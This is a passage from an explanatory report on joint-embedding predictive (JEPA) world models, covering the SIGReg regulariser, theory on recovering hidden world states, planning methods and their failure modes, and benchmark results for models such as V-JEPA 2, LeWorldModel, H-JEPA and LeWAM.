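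Testing the shape of a cloud of embeddings directly in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so SIGReg tests it along one direction at a time. The program draws about 1,024 random directions and projects every embedding in the batch onto each of them, which turns each embedding into a single number per direction. If the cloud is a round Gaussian, the numbers along every direction follow a standard bell curve. A theorem by Harald Cramér and Herman Wold guarantees the converse, that if the numbers follow this curve in all directions, the cloud is a round Gaussian. The program tests only a sample of the possible directions, but it draws new ones at every step.

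SIGReg compares a shadow with the bell curve using a 1983 statistical test by Epps and Pulley. For a chosen number t, the test averages cos(tx) over the projected values x in the batch. For a standard bell curve, this average should be e^(−t²/2). The test adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected averages at 17 values of t between −5 and 5. It also uses sines to detect lopsided shadows. The table shows the average of cos(tx) for three clouds.

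| Shape of the cloud | Average at t = 1 | Average at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian (the target) | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| X shape, projected along one of its lines | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Complete collapse to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SIGReg detects complete collapse because collapsed embeddings are far from its Gaussian target. It also detects the X-shaped distribution that VICReg misses, because half the points land exactly on zero when projected onto this direction.

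The computation SIGReg needs grows in proportion to the size of the batch and of the embedding. The code takes about 50 lines, and λ is the only setting that needs much attention. LeJEPA, the method that combines SIGReg with a prediction loss, needs no slow copy or blocked gradient. Its training loss correlates about 85% with later accuracy, so engineers can compare models without labelled data.

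LeJEPA was simpler than the older method, I-JEPA, took less time to train, and was about as accurate on images. With 304 million parameters and 100 passes through the training data, it averaged 79.5% accuracy across eight image-classification tests. An I-JEPA model with 632 million parameters and 300 passes averaged 78.5%. When each class had only one labelled example, I-JEPA was slightly ahead, at 30.2% to 29.6%.

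*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that SIGReg does not produce the round Gaussian it aims for in practice, and that a round Gaussian is the wrong target. In a round Gaussian, the length of an embedding is independent of its direction, but LeJEPA's prediction loss ties the two together and so conflicts with SIGReg. The paper's alternative, PolarReg, controls lengths and directions separately. On ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. This counts against the round Gaussian, but PolarReg, like SIGReg, prevents collapse by controlling how the embeddings spread out.

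SIGReg hasn't fully replaced the older methods, even in LeCun's work. Zhu and colleagues, including LeCun under his AMI Labs affiliation, built their driving model on a ready-made image encoder that is frozen, meaning that training never changes it. Freezing the encoder prevents it from collapsing, but also from learning anything new about driving. A small trainable network then compresses the encoder's output. This network could collapse, so they use both SIGReg and a blocked gradient to prevent it.

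### When the embedding matches the world

An encoder that hasn't collapsed may still produce embeddings that bear little relation to positions, speeds or other real-world quantities. In late May 2026, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that LeJEPA recovers these quantities under certain conditions.

They describe the world by N hidden quantities z, such as the ball's position and speed, which an unknown process turns into images. The quantities vary independently of one another, their overall statistics stay the same over time, and each step adds random noise. The main theorem also assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution and change according to

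next z = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ (rho), between 0 and 1, measures how closely each value resembles the one before. Suppose the embedding has exactly N numbers and SIGReg has succeeded in making it Gaussian. Then the prediction loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum only if the embedding is a rotation or mirror image of z.

The proof depends on how quickly different features of the world change. If ρ is 0.9, the ball's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. A feature based on the square of the position has a correlation of only 0.81, and one based on the cube about 0.73. Any encoder that distorts the true quantities mixes in these harder-to-predict features, so its loss is higher. The proof checker Lean verified the argument, with some standard background results assumed.

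The paper also proves that, among worlds that meet the three general assumptions, only those with Gaussian quantities have this guarantee. A further theorem shows that an encoder that nearly reaches the minimum nearly recovers z. Another shows that, for goals that a rotation does not affect, planning with a perfectly recovered z is as good as planning with the true quantities.

In artificial worlds that met the assumptions, the encoder recovered more than 99.9% of the variation in up to 2,048 hidden quantities. With 4,096 quantities and a batch of 256 examples, recovery fell to 66%, but increasing the batch to 1,024 restored it. VICReg did as well as SIGReg up to 2,048 quantities, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer SIGReg.

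A simulated arm with two joints shows what happens when the assumptions fail. When the researchers set the joint angles at random from a Gaussian distribution, the encoder recovered up to 95% of their variation. When they instead used consecutive frames from recordings of the arm reaching for targets, the embedding accounted for 71% of the variation in one joint's angle and none of the other's, though the arm needs both joints to reach anything. This is a measured example of the objection about lost detail. The lost joint was very slightly harder to predict, but that can't fully explain the loss, because the encoder recovered the same joint better than the other when the frames were further apart. Frames eight steps apart gave the best balance, with about 80% of the variation recovered for each joint.

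Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data through near-random exploration. AMI Labs may find this difficult, because factory recordings mostly show machines and people pursuing goals, and few manufacturers would let a robot arm move at random on a production line.

Several later papers examine what the theorem leaves out. The theorem allows any rotation of the embedding, so one number may mix the ball's position with its colour. *DSReg* (2026) tries to recover each quantity separately. Angles are also a problem, because a joint at 359° is almost in the same position as one at 1°, but a Gaussian is spread along a straight line and doesn't wrap around. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to rotations, directions and jointed arms, which a robot maker would care about.

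The theorem also requires the embedding to be the same size as the world's hidden state. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) notes that LeWorldModel's embedding has 192 numbers, far more than its simple test worlds need. SIGReg requires embeddings to spread out in every direction, so the surplus numbers have to encode something. It is an open question whether the useful information remains easy to find.

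The theorem covers LeJEPA, which has no predictor and no actions. In a small experiment with eight hidden quantities, adding a predictor hardly changed how well the embedding recovered them, but the proof does not extend to a model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) studies that case and finds that a suitable loss preserves all the information needed to predict the next state, though this doesn't guarantee that the embedding recovers each hidden quantity. That information may be enough for planning, but an engineer who wants to set a safety limit on an arm's speed would also need the embedding to recover the speed.

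### Schmidhuber's claim to the idea

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a world-model pioneer, says LeCun did not invent the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a March 2026 note, which a DEV Community article summarises, he calls JEPA "essentially identical" to a system he and Daniel Prelinger published in 1992.

Schmidhuber and Prelinger's 1992 paper, *Discovering Predictable Classifications*, supports much of this claim. It begins with the words "Henrietta eats". Nobody can predict the next word, but it will probably be a kind of food. Schmidhuber and Prelinger therefore trained one network to classify an input and another to predict that classification from a related input, instead of predicting the input itself. To prevent collapse, they added a second term to the loss that keeps the classifications of different inputs apart. One version of this term rewards variance, as VICReg later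 did.

Their experiments were tiny, with "sentences" of two symbols and images of a few black and white dots. Czinner's *The 90-year-old idea behind JEPA models* quotes LeCun's reply that JEPA is only a name for a general concept, and that the hard part is preventing collapse and getting good results on non-toy problems. He was less polite in a post that the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces, joking that he once wrote f(x) = 0 at school and had therefore invented everything.

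Czinner would credit neither Schmidhuber nor LeCun with the idea. In 1936 the statistician Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of two sets of measurements that agree as closely as possible. It requires each combination to have a fixed variance and no correlation with the others, which rules out collapse. Hotelling's method was linear, so it could not have learned much from video. Schmidhuber and Prelinger deserve credit for the neural version, and LeCun and his colleagues for much of the work that made it useful on real images and video.

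## How a world model is used to choose actions

A trained encoder and predictor can forecast the result of an action, and a separate program, the planner, uses those forecasts to choose what to do. It tries out many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The model doesn't need to be retrained for each new task, because a new goal only changes what the planner searches for. The search can fail even when the predictions are fairly good, and much of the 2026 research on JEPA world models is about why.

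### From a goal image to an action

Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table. The user supplies a goal image, a picture of the table with the block already in place. Planning then works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings.
2. The planner draws several hundred random sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, the predictor estimates the embedding after the first action, uses that estimate as the input for the second action, and so on to the end. Researchers call this a rollout.
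4. The planner gives each sequence a cost, ‖final predicted embedding − goal embedding‖².
5. It keeps the cheapest sequences, draws a new set that resembles them, and repeats steps 3 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new picture, and everything starts again.

Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method. The planner stores a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence. The spread starts wide, so the early sequences differ a lot. After each round, the planner recalculates both numbers from the best sequences and draws the next set from the resulting bell curves, which usually become narrower. The standard planner for LeWorldModel draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best 30. With five predictions per sequence, one plan takes 45,000 predictions.

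Step 6 makes this procedure a form of model predictive control, which engineers have used since the 1950s with equations they wrote by hand. A JEPA planner replaces those equations with a learned model.

A planner can also search by gradient descent. Because the predictor is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. Zhu and colleagues found the cross-entropy method too slow for driving, so their planner scores a fixed list of 256 or 8,192 possible paths. Their goal image was a frame that the car's camera recorded later in the same drive, which a car on the road wouldn't have. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation of goal images and notes that people would more naturally describe many tasks in words.

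### Why the robot plans again after every move

Suppose a planner has five moves to take a point from 0 to 9 on a line, and its model predicts only 90% of each move's true effect. The planner chooses five moves of 2 each, which the model predicts will bring the point to 9. If the planner makes all five moves without checking the point's position along the way, the point ends at 10, missing the target by 1.

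If the planner now observes the true position after every move and spreads the remaining distance evenly over the remaining moves, each move is the distance left ÷ (0.9 × moves left).

| Moves left | Distance left | Next move | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 7.00 | 1.94 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 5.06 | 1.87 | 5.82 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 1.77 | 7.59 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 9.16 |

With replanning, the point ends about 0.16 past the goal. The model is just as wrong as before, and the planner still overshoots by 11%, but that is now 11% of the 1.41 left before the last move instead of the whole distance of 9, because the planner uses each observation to correct for earlier errors. A sixth move would bring the point within 0.02 of the goal.

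Replanning works here because the model gets the direction right, every move changes the position, and a smaller distance always means progress. Any of these conditions can fail with learned models.

### Plans that work only in the model

A sequence of actions can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more sequences the planner tries, the more of the model's mistakes it encounters. If the model wrongly gave an excellent score to one random sequence in 1,000, a planner that tried 20 sequences would probably encounter none of these mistakes, but one that tried 9,000 would encounter about nine.

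Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* One of their tests used DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder, to steer a dot through a door in a wall. They carried out the plan as it stood after each round of the cross-entropy method, without replanning. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Checking whether the predicted outcome looked realistic didn't help, because the predictions for bad plans resembled real training frames.

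The repair uses a small extra network that computes the movement that would connect two successive predicted embeddings. If this differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a worse score. The check raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 76%. On a task with a cube, it also raised the success rate from 70% to 81% for a planner that did replan, so replanning alone had not solved the problem.

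Replanning does not help if the robot's actions leave the scene unchanged. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied simulated agents that push a block to a target. In most settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed still while the model predicted progress. The planner used gradient descent and began each search from its previous plan. Since the scene had not changed, it produced nearly the same plan again, and the agent moved out and back without shifting the block. When the planner used the cross-entropy method instead, the agent moved around more, but in most failures the block still did not move.

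*CriticJEPA* (2026) argues that world models are better at judging plans than at optimising them. A planner that uses the model only as a judge gets its candidate plans from another source, so it has less opportunity to find plans that the model misjudges.

### When a smaller distance isn't progress

The distance between embeddings can also mislead the planner. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) examined LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot has to reach another room through a doorway. In one case they mapped, embedding distance ranked positions correctly only within 12 pixels of the goal. Farther away, some positions had a smaller embedding distance to the goal than everything around them, and in every failed attempt the dot got trapped far from the goal.

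The embeddings still contained the dot's position. You et al. think they lie on a curved surface, but the planner was measuring the straight-line distance between them. Two hairpin bends on a mountain road may similarly be 50 metres apart in a straight line and a kilometre apart by road. The replacement distance measure links stored embeddings to their nearest neighbours and finds the length of the shortest route along the links. For the farthest goals, it raised success from 27% to 95% without any retraining. It also did better than straight-line distance when a perfect simulator replaced the predictor, so prediction errors can't explain the gain.

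Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, instead trained a small network to estimate how many steps separate two frames. For positions equally far apart, its estimate was 24% higher if they were on opposite sides of the wall, while the embedding distance was 4% lower. Planning with this estimate raised success on far goals from 26% to 98%. But with the original LeWorldModel weights, it reached only 34%, while planning with a simple estimate of the dot's position reached 70%. The original predictor was less accurate, and its predicted embeddings differed too much from real ones for the step-counting network to handle well.

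Value-guided planning builds the number of steps into the embedding itself. Destrade and colleagues define a value V(s, g), which is minus the number of steps needed to get from state s to goal g by the best route, with later steps counting slightly less. They train the encoder so that

‖E(s) − E(g)‖ ≈ −V(s, g)

The recordings contain many poor routes, so the training loss gives more weight to the better outcomes. The best version also lets the distance from A to B differ from the distance from B to A, as it should on a steep hill. It solved 63% of the mazes, compared with 54% for the best ordinary JEPA. When the encoder was trained on value and prediction together, success fell to 43%, which suggests the two objectives can conflict, at least in small models.

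Value is also a weak signal far from the goal. If each step counts 2% less than the one before, moving one step closer changes the value by 0.83 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only 0.02 when it is 200 steps away. Destrade and colleagues suggest using several levels of representation for distant goals. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) also uses a directed cost, but learns it from step counts in the recordings, without a separate value estimate.

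### Planning at several levels of detail

Planning is harder for long tasks. Each prediction in a rollout depends on the one before, so errors build up. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on planning error that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, reduce the build-up by predicting the result of a whole sequence of actions instead of chaining single predictions. The number of possible plans grows much faster than the error. With ten options per move, there are 100,000 plans of five moves and 10^25 plans of 25 moves.

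The predictor isn't always the weak point. In TwoRoom, Singh found that predictions 75 steps ahead had only 19% of the error from assuming nothing had moved. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, whose planner chooses complete skills, found that beyond six skills, success was limited by the search rather than the world model.

Some tasks also require a detour. To put a cup on a shelf, an arm may first have to move away from it to pick the cup up, and a planner that measures only the distance to the goal tends to reject that first move. Hierarchical planning breaks such a task into subgoals. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from work at Meta, uses two predictors. The coarse one predicts over longer stretches of time, and its actions are short lists of numbers that each summarise many motor commands. The planner first searches for a coarse plan that reaches the goal. The first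 embedding in that plan becomes the subgoal for a second search, which finds the motor commands. After the robot moves, both levels plan again. With this method, a real robot arm could pick up and place a cup from a single goal image, a task at which the one-level planner never succeeded.

Both levels in that system use the same kind of embedding, but in H-JEPA, the AMI Labs system, Zhang and colleagues gave each level its own. The higher levels have to predict further ahead, so they learn to drop details that change quickly. For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the higher levels kept the robot's position but dropped the pose of its legs. A three-level system reached the goal 73% of the time, against 18% for a single-level model. Most of the gain came from the subgoals, since a system that measured distance at the top level but planned only at the bottom level succeeded 22% of the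 time. The higher levels dropped little detail in tasks where an arm moves objects, because the fast and slow parts of those scenes change at more similar rates. This may be a problem for AMI Labs in factories, where much of the work involves moving objects with an arm.

Adding a level can also make planning worse. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) added a coarse planner on top of LeWorldModel, and success on a block-pushing task with goals 50 steps away fell from 53% to 39%. The coarse search had chosen summarised actions that scored well in the model but were unlike any in the training data, and these produced useless subgoals. Keeping the search close to recorded actions and following the subgoals in a fixed order raised success to 64%.

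Every extra level also needs its own search. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes H-JEPA planners that start with 25 to 800 sequences at each level and refine them over 30 to 90 rounds. It replaces the refinement with a single pass through a network that proposes plans, then uses the world model to pick the best one.

### The six modules of LeCun's design

A planner of this kind is only one part of the agent that LeCun proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The design has six modules, and LeCun does not claim to be the first to propose the individual ideas in it. All six modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how changing an action would change its cost.

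| Module | Role in the design | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world from sensors | Exists, as the encoder |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts several possible futures | Exists for narrow tasks, usually with one predicted future |
| Cost | Combines fixed drives with a critic that predicts future costs | Goal distances and learned values exist; the fixed drives are mostly a proposal |
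| Actor | Proposes action sequences, finds the best and outputs its first action | Exists, as the planner |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Exists only in limited forms |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for each task | Still a proposal |

The fixed part of the cost module works like pain or hunger. For example, an engineer could make a robot's cost high when it is near extreme heat. The critic learns from stored experience which situations lead to high costs later. Value-guided planning is similar, but estimates only the number of steps to one goal.

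Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) brought the actor closer to LeCun's description in *LeWAM* by training a network to propose likely actions, which the planner then refines with the world model. This raised average success on four tasks with distant goals from 11% to 46%.

The configurator is the least developed module. LeCun suggests that one world model could serve every task if the configurator adjusted it for each one, for instance by directing attention to the relevant objects. In the planners described above, researchers do this configuration themselves, choosing the goal, the cost function and how far ahead to plan.

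### What persistent memory would require

LeWorldModel predicts from only its three most recent embeddings. If a person puts a tool in a drawer and closes it, the tool soon disappears from the predictor's input, so the planner can't take it into account.

In LeCun's proposed design, the world model would store states in a short-term memory and look them up later. He compares this memory to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Persistent memory, one of AMI Labs' four aims, would also have to last from one task to the next. The system would need to select what to keep, find the right entry when needed, and correct an entry that is out of date, for example because someone has moved a tool.

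Lee and colleagues built a small part of this to deal with stalls. After each action, their system stores the embedding, the action and the model's prediction error. If the planner later considers a similar action in a similar state, the system adds the stored error to the new prediction, so a push that failed once no longer looks promising. But the system starts every attempt with an empty memory, so a robot that learned in the morning that a drawer was stuck would have to learn it again in the afternoon.

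## What the experiments have shown so far

Most of the evidence for AMI Labs' approach comes from people who were working elsewhere at the time. Meta tested the architecture on real robot arms while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. University groups, often with LeCun as a co-author, have since built much smaller models and tested them mainly in simulation. AMI Labs' name appears on at least two papers from autumn 2026.

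### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained a video encoder with up to 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The encoder learned by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze it and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The predictor received the video and the gripper's position, but no information about what the person was trying to do or whether they had succeeded.

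Meta's team ran the test in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid and collected no training data in either. Each robot had one ordinary camera and received its goals as images. The comparison model, Octo, converts camera images directly into movements. It had already been trained on more than a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on Droid. Each percentage in the table is based on 20 attempts, ten per laboratory.

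| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The world model was much better at handling objects, except for carrying a box. But with only 20 attempts, 16 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%. Chance may also help explain why the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing a box requires grasping it first.

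In one laboratory, the team also planned with Cosmos, a generative world model from Nvidia that predicts the future by generating video. Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose one action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds on the same type of GPU and considered ten times as many candidate actions, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. A pick-and-place job takes 18 actions, so planning one takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos reached the right position in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place.

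This supports LeCun's argument that a planner shouldn't have to generate pixels. However, Meta's team had to adapt Cosmos to control a robot, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. Cosmos's developers might have got better results.

People also did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, the robot received three images in order, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. It moved on to the next image after a fixed number of actions. The robot planned only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper at most about 13 cm.

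The camera's position mattered too. The predictor has to infer from the picture which way the gripper will go when told to move along, say, the arm's x axis. The base of the arm was often out of view, so the picture did not contain enough information to determine the direction. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked for all their experiments. A factory could also fix its cameras in place, but a robot that moves from room to room would need a model that is less sensitive to camera position.

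It is unclear how much the million hours of video helped the robot. On six tests of recognising actions and objects, going from 2 million to 22 million training videos raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. A larger encoder, longer training and longer, sharper clips added another three points, bringing the average to 88.2%. The gain was larger on a test of anticipation, in which the model watched people cooking and had to name the action that would start a second later. The right answer was among its five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. The best earlier system, which used a language model and had 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%.

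### LeWorldModel on a single GPU

LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, came from universities and a Samsung laboratory. LeCun co-authored it as a professor at New York University. Maes and colleagues wanted to show that a JEPA could learn its encoder and predictor together, from raw images, without the elaborate precautions against collapse that earlier models needed. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. Its loss has only two terms, the prediction error and SIGReg.

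The model plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which relies on a large pretrained image encoder, and completes a plan in under a second. Most of the speedup comes from representing each frame with a single embedding. DINO-WM uses one for every image patch, so its predictor has about 200 times as much to process.

The researchers tested LeWorldModel on four simulated tasks. TwoRoom is the task with a dot and a doorway. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. Gao and Xu of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who did not work on LeWorldModel, report the following success rates for LeWorldModel, two rival models and their own Fast LeWorldModel.

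| World model | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97% | 78% | 78% | 65% | 79.5% |
| DINO-WM | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% | 84.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% | 85.8% |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 90.5% |
| Fast LeWorldModel with consistency check | 98% | 90% | 98% | 82% | 92.0% |

LeWorldModel does best on Push-T and, relative to its rivals, worst on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg works badly in such a simple world, where the embedding has far more numbers than it needs. They attribute the model's weaker result on Cube to the more complex three-dimensional scene, which is harder for a small encoder to learn than for one already trained on over a hundred million photographs.

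LeWorldModel's lead on Push-T looks less secure in a later comparison by many of the same researchers. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) measured 94% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM. They also tested a simple imitation method that copies recorded behaviour and has no world model. It scored only 75% on Push-T, but on Cube, which involves moving a cube a short distance, it beat LeWorldModel's planning by 84% to 72%.

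Gao and Xu's version, which doesn't chain single predictions, cut planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds in their tests. The consistency check makes the model predict the end of each plan both directly and through an intermediate point, and penalises plans for which the two predictions disagree. *PACE-WM* (2026) reached 98% on Reacher by giving the predictor a memory of the actions already taken. The score was 84% without any memory and 86% with a memory of past images. Planning times are hard to compare between papers. For example, *PACE-WM* lists more than 100 seconds for LeWorldModel, but that covers planning for 50 simulated environments at once.

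Maes and colleagues also tested whether LeWorldModel detects impossible events. Developmental psychologists run a similar test on infants by showing them a toy that seems to pass through a wall and measuring whether they look longer. For LeWorldModel, the researchers played recordings and measured, frame by frame, how far the model's prediction was from the embedding of the next frame. In three of the simulated environments, this error jumped when an object teleported to a random place. The error rose less when an object abruptly changed colour, and that rise was not statistically significant.

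The colour change is a useful control because it suggests that the model was reacting to a break in the object's path, not to anything unusual. But teleportation is an obvious violation of physics, and a ball that rolls slightly uphill would be a harder test.

### What a change of colour does to planning

In late May 2026, Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel doesn't cope well with unfamiliar colours when it has to plan, although the surprise test might suggest it would. They built *stable-worldmodel*, an open platform for testing world models, partly because research groups kept rewriting the same planning programs with small differences. The platform can change one feature of a simulated scene at a time. The table shows how often three models solved Push-T after such changes.

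| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Even with nothing changed, LeWorldModel succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 94% in the same study's standard test. This was probably because the starting positions and goals no longer came from recordings of an expert, so they included situations the model had rarely seen. Changing the background colour, which has no effect on how a block moves, cut its success rate to 6%. DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the agent changed colour, but it was already low.

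Maes and colleagues found that the ranges of prediction error for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the size of the error was a poor predictor of success. This helps to reconcile the result with the surprise test, since a model can make small errors in a recoloured scene and still choose bad actions.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) paired this preprint with Klindt and colleagues' proof about LeJEPA and called them the "sharpest technical test yet" of LeCun's company. The preprint lists LeCun as a New York University professor, and its models are small and trained on a single task. Such a model's training data contains only one colour scheme, so the model can't learn from it that colour doesn't matter.

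Larger encoders that have seen more varied video seem to cope better with damaged or incomplete images. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) paired the same kind of small predictor with several frozen encoders and compared how well a planner did with each on simulated manipulation tasks. When the images were corrupted or partly covered, the planner completed 83 of 180 attempts with V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to Meta's V-JEPA 2. It completed 12 with VideoPrism, which learned partly by matching related examples, and 1 with VideoMAEv2, which learned by reconstructing pixels. This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting embeddings teaches a network more useful things than predicting pixels, though the planner still failed more than half of its attempts with V-JEPA 2.1.

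Other researchers have tried to fix the small models. *AdaJEPA* (2026) keeps adjusting the world model while the robot works, using the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. This nearly doubled success at pushing objects with shapes that were not in the training data. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) predicts the whole future path at once instead of one step at a time, and its performance drops less when irrelevant parts of the picture change.

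### Which encoder to plan with

The most systematic comparison of design choices is *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* by Basile Terver, LeCun and three colleagues. Terver has since listed AMI Labs as an affiliation. According to Zhu and colleagues, the best configuration in the study combined a predictor that receives the action at every layer with a frozen DINOv3 encoder, a large network that other researchers had trained on still images. Training the predictor on predictions over several steps was optional.

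DINOv3 did better than V-JEPA 2's encoder, which counts against the argument that machines should learn about the world from video. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv3 describes every part of an image in detail. A planner that has to put a block in an exact position may need this detail more than knowledge of how people cook or play sport. The result does not favour generative models either, because DINOv3, like V-JEPA 2, learns without reconstructing pixels.

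### Papers from AMI Labs

Zhu and colleagues' driving model, AD-E2E-JEPA, started from Terver's configuration. Two of the four authors, LeCun and Wancong Zhang, list both AMI Labs and New York University as affiliations, so the model is partly the company's work. The accurate world models the team tried first needed more than a minute to plan each scene. Compressing the embeddings made planning about 100 times faster. Planning with 256 possible paths then took 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

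The goals were 20 metres away on average. The car's planned final position was off by an average of 4.0 metres when the planner chose from 256 paths and 2.8 metres when it chose from 8,192. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the planner with the larger set of paths scored 72.9 with penalties for unsafe driving and 86.5 without them. Its cost function contains only the distance to the goal image, so it doesn't penalize a path through another car.

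The researchers also used part of the trained model to start an ordinary imitation system, which learns to copy human drivers. That system scored 85.4 with the safety penalties included, 12.5 points more than the planner, even though the planner had an image of where the car should end up. The world model's training helped the imitator, which scored 80.2 without it. At least in this study, the learned embeddings were more useful than the planning.

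H-JEPA, the planner with several levels, is the clearer case of AMI Labs' own research, because all five authors list the company as an affiliation. Zhang and colleagues trained it on simulated mazes and on Droid, the same collection that Meta used. Every Droid recording has a different room, lighting and objects. Such varied data should make a model less fragile, but it caused a new failure.

With the usual two-term loss, the encoder learned to represent the room rather than the robot. The background is easy to predict because it stays the same from one frame to the next, while the arm's position can be predicted only from the robot's actions. SIGReg did not prevent this because it requires embeddings to differ from one another, and embeddings of different rooms already differ. In Droid, differences between recordings accounted for 75% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 28%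 in the simulated Cube task, where the scene hardly changes.

To fix this, the researchers added a third loss term, called inverse dynamics. A small extra network predicts which action came between two successive embeddings, which it can't do if the encoder has discarded information about the arm. With the new term, the single-level model worked on Droid, and adding a second level improved performance while using less computation.

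This wasn't a test on a robot. Nobody can replay a recording with different actions, so Zhang and colleagues compared the path that the system planned for the gripper with the path that the human operator had taken:

fidelity = (error of not moving − error of the plan) ÷ error of not moving

A score of 100% means the plan matches the human's path exactly, 0% means it is no better than leaving the arm still, and a negative score means it is worse. The measure gives no credit for a different path that would have worked equally well. It also can't show whether the gripper would have dropped the object. The researchers say the next step is a trial on a physical robot.

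The same failure occurs when the scene is fixed and only a small part of it moves. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), plain LeWorldModel almost never succeeded at such a pushing task, and its embeddings did not contain the position of either the pusher or the object. An inverse-dynamics term for the encoder raised success to about 30%, and a similar term for the predictor brought it to about 35%. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls the general problem "physical representation laziness" and addresses it by training the encoder to output physical quantities directly, which requires someone to supply their values.

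These repairs complicate LeCun's recipe. LeWorldModel was attractive because it needed only two loss terms and no information about the task. In a factory, where a camera might see a large hall with one small moving arm, a third term looks necessary. That term is easy to add if the robot logs its own actions, but ordinary internet video has no such log.

### LeWAM and learned suggestions

LeWAM produced some of the strongest results of autumn 2026. Fu and colleagues, at universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada, released it in October. LeCun was not involved, but one of the four authors, Randall Balestriero, listed AMI Labs as an affiliation on the H-JEPA paper the same month. The system has about 17 million parameters and learns an encoder, a predictor and a policy (the network that proposes actions to the planner) in one training run.

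Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. The gap was widest when a robot had to keep touching or gripping things. On the Transport task, LeWAM scored 83.3% and LeWorldModel 2.8%, and on a tool-hanging task, the scores were 94.7% and 35.4%. LeWAM also produced about 52 plans a second, while LeWorldModel produced fewer than two.

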